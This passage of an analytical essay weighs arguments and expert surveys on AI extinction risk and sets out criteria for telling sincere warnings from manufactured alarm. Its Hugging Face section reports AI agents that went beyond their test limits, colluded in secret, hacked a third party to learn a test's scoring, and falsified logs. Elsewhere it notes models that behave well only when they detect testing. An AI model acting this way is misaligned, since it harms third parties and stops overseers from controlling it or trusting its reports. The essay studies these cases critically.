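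The third premise still holds because it covers only credible scenarios. A credible scenario needs a mechanism that others can examine and some evidence that its steps can happen. Rowland and Molina's warning about the ozone layer met that standard in 1974, before anyone had measured the damage.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the fear of extinction is overblown, rejects the second premise instead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his statements on the Lex Fridman Podcast with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control a superintelligence forever. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers will meet each danger while it is small and devise a countermeasure, as they did with spam. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they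 disagree about whether small failures will teach developers enough to prevent a large one.

LeCun has a point, since there can be warning signs before an irreversible harm. A dam may leak for months before it bursts. But engineers learn from a leak only if the burst would come from the same weakness, and a more capable AI system might fail in a way that weaker ones never did. The rest of the argument needs only the safer claim that people who wait for *conclusive* proof of an irreversible harm may act too late.

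Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes of the podcast. Of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about extinction, 40.1% concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts and 11.1% values. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the exact percentages depend on how the models sorted the arguments. Still, the pattern is a reason to hold the hearing, because researchers can test claims about causes but cannot settle a clash of values by experiment.

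### What experts believe

The fourth premise is that AI extinction is a credible scenario. The nearest thing to an official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair and published in February. They judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision. They found wide disagreement among experts about how likely such an escape was. They also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a model might behave well only during tests.

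Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, so he was not a neutral chairman. But the report he chaired is far more cautious than that statement. It warns that governments that act early may adopt useless rules and be stuck with them, but that waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the probability of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at about 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

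These estimates are not very reliable, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. The same respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. It is hard to see how both could be right. Their 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

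More recent surveys have dealt mainly with timing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert saw an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100, on a demanding definition. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. On that view the danger is real enough to discuss, but much less urgent than Coxon thinks. Surveys cannot measure the risk of extinction, but they do show that a large share of the people who know the technology have heard the argument and will not dismiss it. That is roughly all the expert support the third premise needs.

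### Assumptions in the academic literature

Experts could all be relying on the same bad assumptions, and Bareis and colleagues looked for these in academic writing about AI and extinction. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and read the 81 papers that remained after they discarded duplicates and marginal papers. Many papers treated AI as a rival overtaking people in one contest after another, and inferred general intelligence from success at games and tests. A considerable number tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Others calculated the probability or date of events that have never happened. Hardly any discussed who owns and pays for the chips and data centres, or how politics might change the course of AI development.

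Writers who bring in consciousness add a doubtful premise that the argument does not need, because a machine can pursue the wrong aim without being conscious, just as a chess program can win without being conscious. Their neglect of money and materials is more serious, because a shortage of either could delay or prevent superintelligence. David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the sample, argues that growth in AI will run into resource limits and the laws of physics.

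Bareis and colleagues conclude that AI extinction is better described as a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have, than as a future policymakers must prioritize. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They show that many published papers argue carelessly, which is a reason to trust those papers less, but a conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it are careless. They also left out most of the books, blogs and unreviewed papers in the debate, and they searched the literature almost two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

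### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. In August, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose was apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents also falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

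In the incident, AI agents acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. They cooperated when OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and covered their tracks. OpenAI also supervised them poorly, since it took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had already made it public. VOA adds that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal.

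This is good evidence for two steps in the argument for extinction risk. The first is that a system trained to score well may pursue the score in ways its engineers never intended, and the second is that it may deceive the people overseeing it. Until 2026, much of the evidence for the second step came from arranged scenarios, such as Anthropic's blackmail test. OpenAI arranged a hacking test, so the agents were expected to hack something, but it did not arrange the message board, the choice of victim or the false logs.

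The incident does not show a path to extinction. A system that tries to find out how a test works is very far from one with a goal that requires getting rid of humanity. OpenAI was able to act against the agents once it knew about them. Extinction would require a system that people could not stop even after discovering it, and that had some means of killing nearly everyone. The attack on Hugging Face is not evidence of either. LeCun could even cite it as the kind of small, recoverable failure from which he expects engineers to learn, though it will support his view only if they do learn from it.

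### Sixty years without an explosion

Some critics say there is no evidence at all. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) traces the fear of extinction to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi argues that the theory needs three things that nobody has observed in the sixty years since: AI that keeps improving itself, AI that is strategically aware, and lethal misalignment that engineers cannot correct.

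The first claim is somewhat dated. El Louadi approvingly quoted the view that humans control the relevant choices "at every stage" of AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure deserves some suspicion because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI now does a good deal of the work of improving AI, but nobody has shown that it can keep doing so without people, so on a strict reading El Louadi is still right.

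He also argued that progress was slowing. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose steeply. But scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving at other things.

El Louadi did not say what would count as strategic awareness, but agents that coordinate in secret and falsify records have at least some of what the phrase suggests. His third claim still holds, as nobody has observed lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. But waiting to observe it would be a mistake, because by then many people would probably be dead and it would no longer be a risk in Beck's terms.

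El Louadi answers that the absence of these things after so long should make people more sceptical. It should, but how much depends on how likely they were to have appeared by now if the danger were real. For most of those sixty years no machine could write a sensible paragraph, so people who believed Good and people who did not would have expected the same uneventful record. Suppose, using invented figures, that this record up to November 2025 was certain if there was no danger and 95% likely if there was. Someone who began by putting the probability of danger at 10% should then lower it to about 9.5%.

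The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise, provided "credible" means only that the mechanism can be examined and that some of its early steps have happened. Several later steps remain conjecture. The evidence is enough to justify a public hearing, but it does not establish Hubinger's 10% or any other figure.

### Beck's emancipatory catastrophism

Beck hoped that a public that took such dangers seriously would also act. In his 2006 London lecture, he drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that the shock of danger is a call for a new beginning, but added that people often fail to notice or use the opportunity. In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, which grew out of a July 2014 lecture in Seoul, he divided the process into three steps.

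When people anticipate a global catastrophe, they feel that it violates basic, unwritten norms of human existence and civilization. This causes what Beck called an *anthropological shock*, in which whole populations feel permanently marked by something horrendous and begin to see the world and do politics differently. The last step is a *social catharsis*, in which people connect problems they had always treated as separate and arrive at new standards of justice.

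Beck's example was Hurricane Katrina, which hit Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Researchers had already documented that floods hurt some groups more than others, but environmental justice campaigners had not taken up flooding. After the storm, scholars and activists linked the flooding of New Orleans to the history of American racism, and then to the question of who suffers from climate change around the world. Beck insisted that none of this happens automatically. "Carrier groups", such as activists, have to explain what the threat is, who its victims are, who is responsible and what everyone else should do.

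The example of Katrina does not quite fit Beck's theory, because his first step is about anticipation, and Katrina had already happened and killed more than a thousand people. It remains unclear whether something that has not occurred can shock people in this way. In the case of extinction, the shock would have to come beforehand, because nobody would be left afterward for the catharsis.

Beck also made his theory very hard to refute by writing that people come to expect reform of law, politics and the economy "even if it fails at conferences and in politics". Successful negotiations should not count as evidence for the theory if it also allows for failed ones. But a reader can still ask whether rival governments have made new commitments, and what those commitments require them to give up.

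The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have been among the carrier groups for warnings about AI since 2023. In the summer of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and then Coxon's posts came as something like a shock. Within weeks the subject had reached the United Nations and a summit between the United States and China.

### From the Security Council to Shenzhen

In a briefing on 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. It was remarkable that the heads of two competing companies described the dangers of their own products to governments that are also rivals. But the briefing was not binding. To bind its members, the council would have to pass a resolution, which any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto.

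Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to report incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the Americans called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

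The channel was little more than an intention, because the White House had not said when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thought they would be likely to use the channel if an agent broke into websites in either country, so the Hugging Face case may have given the diplomats an example to work from. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

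The talks did continue. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency was vaguer, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

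A promise about military decisions is worth having, though it would not restrain an AI company that lost control of a model in its own laboratory. The promise was also not entirely new. In November 2024, well before the warnings of 2026, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump also rejected stronger measures at the Shenzhen summit. He conceded that AI had "some bad elements" but said the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His government continued to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but neither had agreed to slow anything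 down.

The incidents of the summer probably helped bring about this limited cooperation, but it is much less than the change in people's sense of justice that Beck described in 2015. It looks more like what he called "cosmopolitan realpolitik" in 2006, in which states cooperate across borders because it serves their own interests. Such cooperation can be useful, but it tends to be narrow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, but went on building new warheads for decades.

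## Tests for telling anticipation from manufactured alarm

A public hearing on AI extinction achieves little unless its audience can tell a well-founded warning from manufactured alarm. Manufactured alarm is alarm that someone raises or exaggerates for a purpose other than preventing the harm, without due regard to the evidence. Beck said that the boundary between justified concern and hysteria was blurring, but never explained how to redraw it. Most people ask whether the disaster happened, whether the speaker meant the warning, or whether the speaker stood to gain, but none of these tests works.

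### Outcome, sincerity and interest

Outcomes are an unreliable test because a disaster that people prevented can look just like one that was never coming, and if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Bareis and colleagues count AI extinction among the futures that no one can prove or disprove, and think people can only judge how plausible it is.

A deadline may not make an extinction warning much easier to test. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity is still alive ten years later, she should lower her confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was by far the most likely result under either figure. Survival would be strong evidence only against a claim that extinction was nearly certain.

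Whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether the person giving it is sincere. William Miller, a farmer and preacher from New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by March 1844. When March passed, his followers settled on 22 October, and some of them believed it enough to give away their possessions or leave their crops in the fields, but they were wrong. A man who sells burglar alarms may not care whether his customers lose anything, but there may still be burglars in the neighbourhood.

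Sincerity is also hard to judge from outside, because people who sound calm in public may be frightened. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report that translates Coxon's thread at length, includes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words to seem reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private.

A claim is not false just because the speaker has an interest in making it. Few would deny this in principle, but people disagree about how much a motive should count.

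### How much a warning is worth

A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener gives some danger a 5% chance of being real (all figures here are invented), and a chief executive then warns about it. He was 90% likely to give the warning if the danger is real and 60% likely even if it is not, because warnings bring his company attention. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5.

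In 1,000 cases like this, the danger would be real in 50, and the executive would issue a warning in 45 of those. He would also issue a warning in 570 of the 950 cases where the danger isn't real. Of the 615 warnings, 45 would be about a real danger, so the listener should now put the chance that the danger is real at about 7%.

Suppose instead that he does something costly, such as giving up a large fortune, and that he was 30% likely to do it if the danger is real but only 5% likely if it is not. The ratio is then 6, which raises the listener's estimate from 5% to 24%. If he was equally likely to warn either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%.

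A speaker's interest in giving a warning makes it weaker evidence of danger, but does not normally make it evidence against the danger. It would be evidence against the danger only if the speaker were *more* likely to give the warning when there was none, and a critic who treats a company's warning as a reason for disbelief needs to explain why that would be so. The same reasoning applies to people with an interest in reassurance. If an AI company would call its product safe whether or not it was, its claim is not evidence of safety.

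Silence from the AI companies is also evidence. If a warning would have raised the estimate from 5% to 7%, silence should lower it, to about 1.3% on the same figures. Someone who would ignore the companies' silence cannot consistently treat their warnings as evidence.

It is often hard to say how likely a costly act would have been without the danger. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since he had left without his shares. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their shares. But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he still had a stake in the industry's success. He may also have left after four months because he disliked the job, though few people who leave for that reason then accuse two employers of endangering humanity.

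Companies' motives are even harder to judge. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Forgoing billions of dollars looks costly, but a company whose agents had just broken into other people's computers might also have expected a low share price and many lawsuits.

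Any sacrifice is also limited as evidence of danger, because it is evidence of what somebody believes and bears on the danger only as far as the belief does. Suppose researchers would come to believe in the danger 60% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it is not. Learning that one of them believes in it then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and no act that merely reveals the belief can have a higher one, however great the sacrifice. The jump to 24% requires the belief to be at least six times as likely when the danger is real. Miller's followers gave up a great deal, but they would have believed him whatever was going to happen in October.

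Bareis and colleagues complain that numbers make predictions about AI seem more objective than they are. The same caution applies to the invented figures here, which show how evidence combines but don't estimate the true chance of extinction.

### Ten warnings or one

Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimate of 5% to about 75%, so a long list of signatures can look overwhelming. But if nine of the speakers only repeat what the first one told them, the estimate should rise only to about 7%. Warnings about AI fall between these cases. Many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had learned the argument from one another, and the Anthropic staff who backed Coxon worked with the same models as he did and talked to the same people.

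Reassurances can depend on one another in the same way. Several executives who say that AI is under control may all rely on the same benchmark, or on the assumption that future systems will resemble present ones.

Selective reporting also weakens the sum. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300. At a hypothetical company of similar size, with 5,000 employees, each might have a one-in-1,000 chance of resigning in public alarm if there is no danger and a six-in-1,000 chance if there is. A resignation by an employee picked in advance would then have a likelihood ratio of 6. But the chance that at least one employee resigns is more than 99% even without any danger, so a reader who hears only that somebody has resigned in alarm learns almost nothing about whether the danger is real.

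Such a reader needs to know how many resigned. On these figures, about five of the 5,000 employees would resign in alarm if there is no danger, and about thirty if there is. Newspapers rarely report that number, because employees who stay in their jobs are not news. Selection can also make alarm look rarer than it is, as when employees keep quiet because they signed a promise not to criticize the company.

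### Six better criteria

Counting speakers and weighing their sacrifices can only do so much, so it is better to examine the warning itself. Six things make it less likely that a warning is manufactured alarm:

1. The speaker explains how the harm would come about.
2. The speaker makes some claims that could turn out to be wrong.
3. The speaker revises the warning when the evidence changes.
4. Outsiders can check the evidence.
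5. Investors, regulators and the public all hear the same message.
6. The proposed remedy is proportionate to the claim and binds the speaker as well as everyone else.

Readers can judge how a speaker treats the evidence by whether they explain a mechanism, make checkable claims, revise their claims and allow outside access. A consistent message and support for a binding remedy show whether the speaker is really trying to avert the harm. Each of these six tests has counterexamples, so none is decisive.

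A stated mechanism gives other people something to challenge, as Rowland and Molina's chemistry did. Speakers often leave the mechanism out. Koçak and colleagues analyzed the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast and found that the guests stated more than 90% of their factual premises but left about a third of their causal ones unspoken. A warning can still be right without a mechanism. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia correctly warned that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, was causing severe birth defects, although scientists took decades to work out how.

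A detailed mechanism can also make a weak warning sound strong. If a story needs seven things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 21% chance, even though each step seems likely. But that figure leaves out any other routes there may be to the same disaster.

The second criterion is that a claim could turn out to be wrong. Amodei's botnet forecast meets it fairly well, because its deadline is September 2027. The blogger eido-askayo (2026) reports a forecast that is easier to check in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. In June 2026 Anthropic said that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies might have models as capable as Mythos and might release them without similar safeguards. By June 2027 anyone will be able to count such models, although the word "might" makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Meeting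 this criterion is not enough, since Miller and his followers named a day for their prophecy but had no good evidence for it.

Revising a claim shows that the speaker is paying attention. Ozone scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and later raised them. Critics can pass this test too, as Narayanan did when he withdrew the distraction argument. But Miller's followers also revised their prediction after March 1844, by moving the date and keeping the rest. Anthropic revised its promise to stop training just as the promise was becoming inconvenient. A revision is more convincing when the speaker said beforehand what would change their mind. It also helps if the revisions do not all go the same way, because a forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be gloomier should make this year's gloomier.

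Outside access matters a lot with AI because the companies hold most of the evidence, but it is becoming less informative. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that models might be aware of its tests, which it called a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Coxon told Mills that this was now "just a daily fact" of working with the models. A model that recognizes a test may behave well because of it, so a bad result is usually more informative than a good one, though a model might also misbehave because it mistakes the test for a game.

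Some people have good reasons to refuse access. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission so that German scientists would not read them. The public could not check whether anyone could build an atomic bomb, but the danger was real. AI companies can give a similar reason for withholding instructions for making biological weapons, but hardly for withholding how many people they employ on safety or how much computing power those people get.

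The same-message criterion tests whether speakers tell each audience what it wants to hear. Anthropic does rather badly on it, because it appears to have given investors a milder warning than the public heard. thezvi, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, complains that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Hubinger told the public that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. If Anthropic used fear of extinction mainly as marketing to investors, one would expect the prospectus to contain the most frightening version.

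Using different words for different audiences need not be dishonest. A surgeon explains an operation one way to a patient and another way to an anaesthetist. A message can also be consistent but false, as when British ministers in the BSE affair told shoppers, farmers and other European governments alike that British beef was safe.

Finally, people who believe a terrible warning should want a proportionate remedy and accept it themselves. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, Hindustan Times reports. That seems low for a company whose employees fear for humanity, but safety work may need more people and fewer chips than other research, and one week is a small sample. Anthropic's conditions for slowing down are a bigger difficulty. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators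 on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. It also told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to improve AI.

A month after filing that prospectus, Amodei asked for his compulsory waiting period. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want a rule for everyone without being willing to slow down alone. But it has to want the rule even if it would lose customers as a result, and outsiders won't know whether Anthropic does until a legislature is about to pass one. The criterion can also mislead, since a doctor who smokes is still right that smoking causes cancer. Hinton has no AI company to slow down, so he could not bind himself in this way.

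### Four claims compared

The table applies the criteria to four claims: Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public, the passage on existential risk in the company's prospectus, Coxon's resignation thread, and LeCun's claim in a 2024 podcast interview that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable.

| Criterion | Mythos Preview | Prospectus | Coxon | LeCun |
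|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Yes: the model finds and exploits software flaws | Partly: more on misuse and misbehaviour than on extinction | Partly: racing companies cut corners, but he does not say how people would die | Yes: countermeasures keep pace, and nobody keeps a lead for long |
| Could be shown wrong | Yes: testers could have found the model weak | Hardly: no date or probability | Partly: colleagues could have denied sharing the fear | Partly: he gives no dates |
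| Revision | Partly: Anthropic widened access in stages | Partly: the law requires corrections before a sale | Too early to tell | One interview cannot show it |
| Outside access | Yes: a British government institute tested it | Little: readers cannot check most of the safety claims | No: he released no documents | Yes: the argument needs no secret evidence |
| Same message to all | Yes: investors read much the same account | No: milder than senior staff are in public | Yes, in the interviews he gave | Yes: he often says it in public |
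| Proportionate, binding remedy | Yes: Anthropic restricted its own product | No: it promises effort without any assurance of success | Yes: he left, and he wants agreed limits | No: nothing would bind him or his employer if he were wrong |

Mythos Preview does best on these tests. Anthropic's later account to investors matched what it had told the public. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that the company told investors it had limited the release because of the model's hacking abilities and might have given up short-term revenue. The later expansion of access also fitted the stated reason. eido-askayo reports that in June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some that run power, water and health systems. Defenders of these systems most need time to make repairs, though the organizations that run them are also valuable customers.

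Anthropic's warning about Mythos was also the smallest of the three alarming claims. It concerned an existing model and a familiar kind of crime, so testers could check it, whereas nobody can examine a superintelligence that does not exist. The criteria therefore favour near and limited dangers over distant and enormous ones, and a reader who only counted how many criteria each warning met would never take an extinction warning as seriously as one about burst pipes. A low score can mean that the speaker was careless with the evidence, or only that little evidence is available yet.

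The prospectus does badly mainly because of the kind of document it is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls its contents the wildest risk factors in history, and a chart with her article compares the length of risk-factor sections in several technology companies' filings. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that poses little apparent threat to humanity, used 50,400. The length of these sections seems to reflect lawyers' caution more than the size of the danger.

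Anthropic does describe some mechanisms in the document. According to CBS News, it told investors that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also listed conditions that would make extreme risks worse, such as people misusing advanced systems or turning them into weapons. Its response to these risks is weaker. The company says it tries to reduce them but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

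The filing is also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. This is a good idea, because people who never buy a share can still lose their jobs or their lives. But the second prospectus would have to be enforceable, or it would be no more binding than the essays chief executives already publish.

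Coxon proposed more in his thread than his critics acknowledged. Forlini wrote that Coxon did not say what people should do, apart from urging researchers to call for different conditions. In the text that Yeniçağ translated, he wrote that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American laboratories more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He drafted no law and named no official, but such a ban matches the scale of the danger he described. Forlini's criticism of his evidence is stronger. She quotes Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information".

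LeCun's claim deserves the same scrutiny, because people can stage safety as well as danger. At the time of the interview he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which wanted to publish its models without heavy restrictions. As with Coxon and Anthropic, this interest does not make him wrong. Koçak and colleagues set out his reasoning in detail. He argues that an AI system used to manipulate people will end up talking to those people's AI assistants, which will be at least as clever and will block the attack much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

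This mechanism is real, and engineers can test parts of it. It works better against persuasion than against hacking, because an assistant that answers messages does not repair a power station. Breakthroughs that spread quickly also reach attackers. Anthropic staged its release of Mythos on the opposite assumption, that defenders would fall behind without a head start. LeCun may still be right that defenders would catch up, but he gave no date by which the assistants should exist, and if he is wrong, other people will be harmed too.

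Bareis and colleagues offer a rival checklist for extinction scenarios. Some of their questions improve on the six criteria, such as whether a writer has considered who owns the infrastructure and whether the economy can supply what the scenario needs. These are good ways to examine a mechanism. They also ask about metaphors, tone and the speaker's interests, which help to explain why a scenario spreads but don't establish whether it is correct. Their work does pass the access test, because they published the full list of papers they reviewed and anyone can read those papers and disagree. Their checklist is meant for people who raise the alarm, but there should also be one for reassurances.

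### One warning at a time

Anthropic was responsible for both the Mythos statement and the prospectus, yet the two did very differently on these tests. It therefore makes little sense to call AI warnings in general either hype or sincere anticipation. Even one speaker's warnings can vary greatly in quality within a single day. Coxon told Mills that people in the industry sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China, which helped them justify pressing on. If so, some people who give careful warnings about AI also exaggerate the threat from their competitors, and the exaggeration is useful to them in a way that the careful warnings are not.

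One bad warning does not show that the danger is unreal. But if many able people have looked hard for a good argument and found only poor ones, that is some evidence that no good argument exists. This evidence is weak while the subject is changing quickly, because people who observe an incident such as the Hugging Face attack may be able to make a good argument that earlier writers could not.

A warning can also be both self-serving and justified. The Mythos statement was both, since it brought Anthropic good publicity and British government testers confirmed much of it. The publicity alone does not show that Anthropic was indifferent to the evidence or had some aim other than preventing the harm, and a critic would have to show both to call the statement manufactured alarm.

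People can judge a warning first as testimony and then as an argument. As testimony, it counts for less the more likely the speaker was to give it even if it were false. The strength of the argument does not depend on who makes it. If a burglar alarm salesman shows a householder that her back door does not lock, she should get it repaired, and she can buy the lock from someone else.
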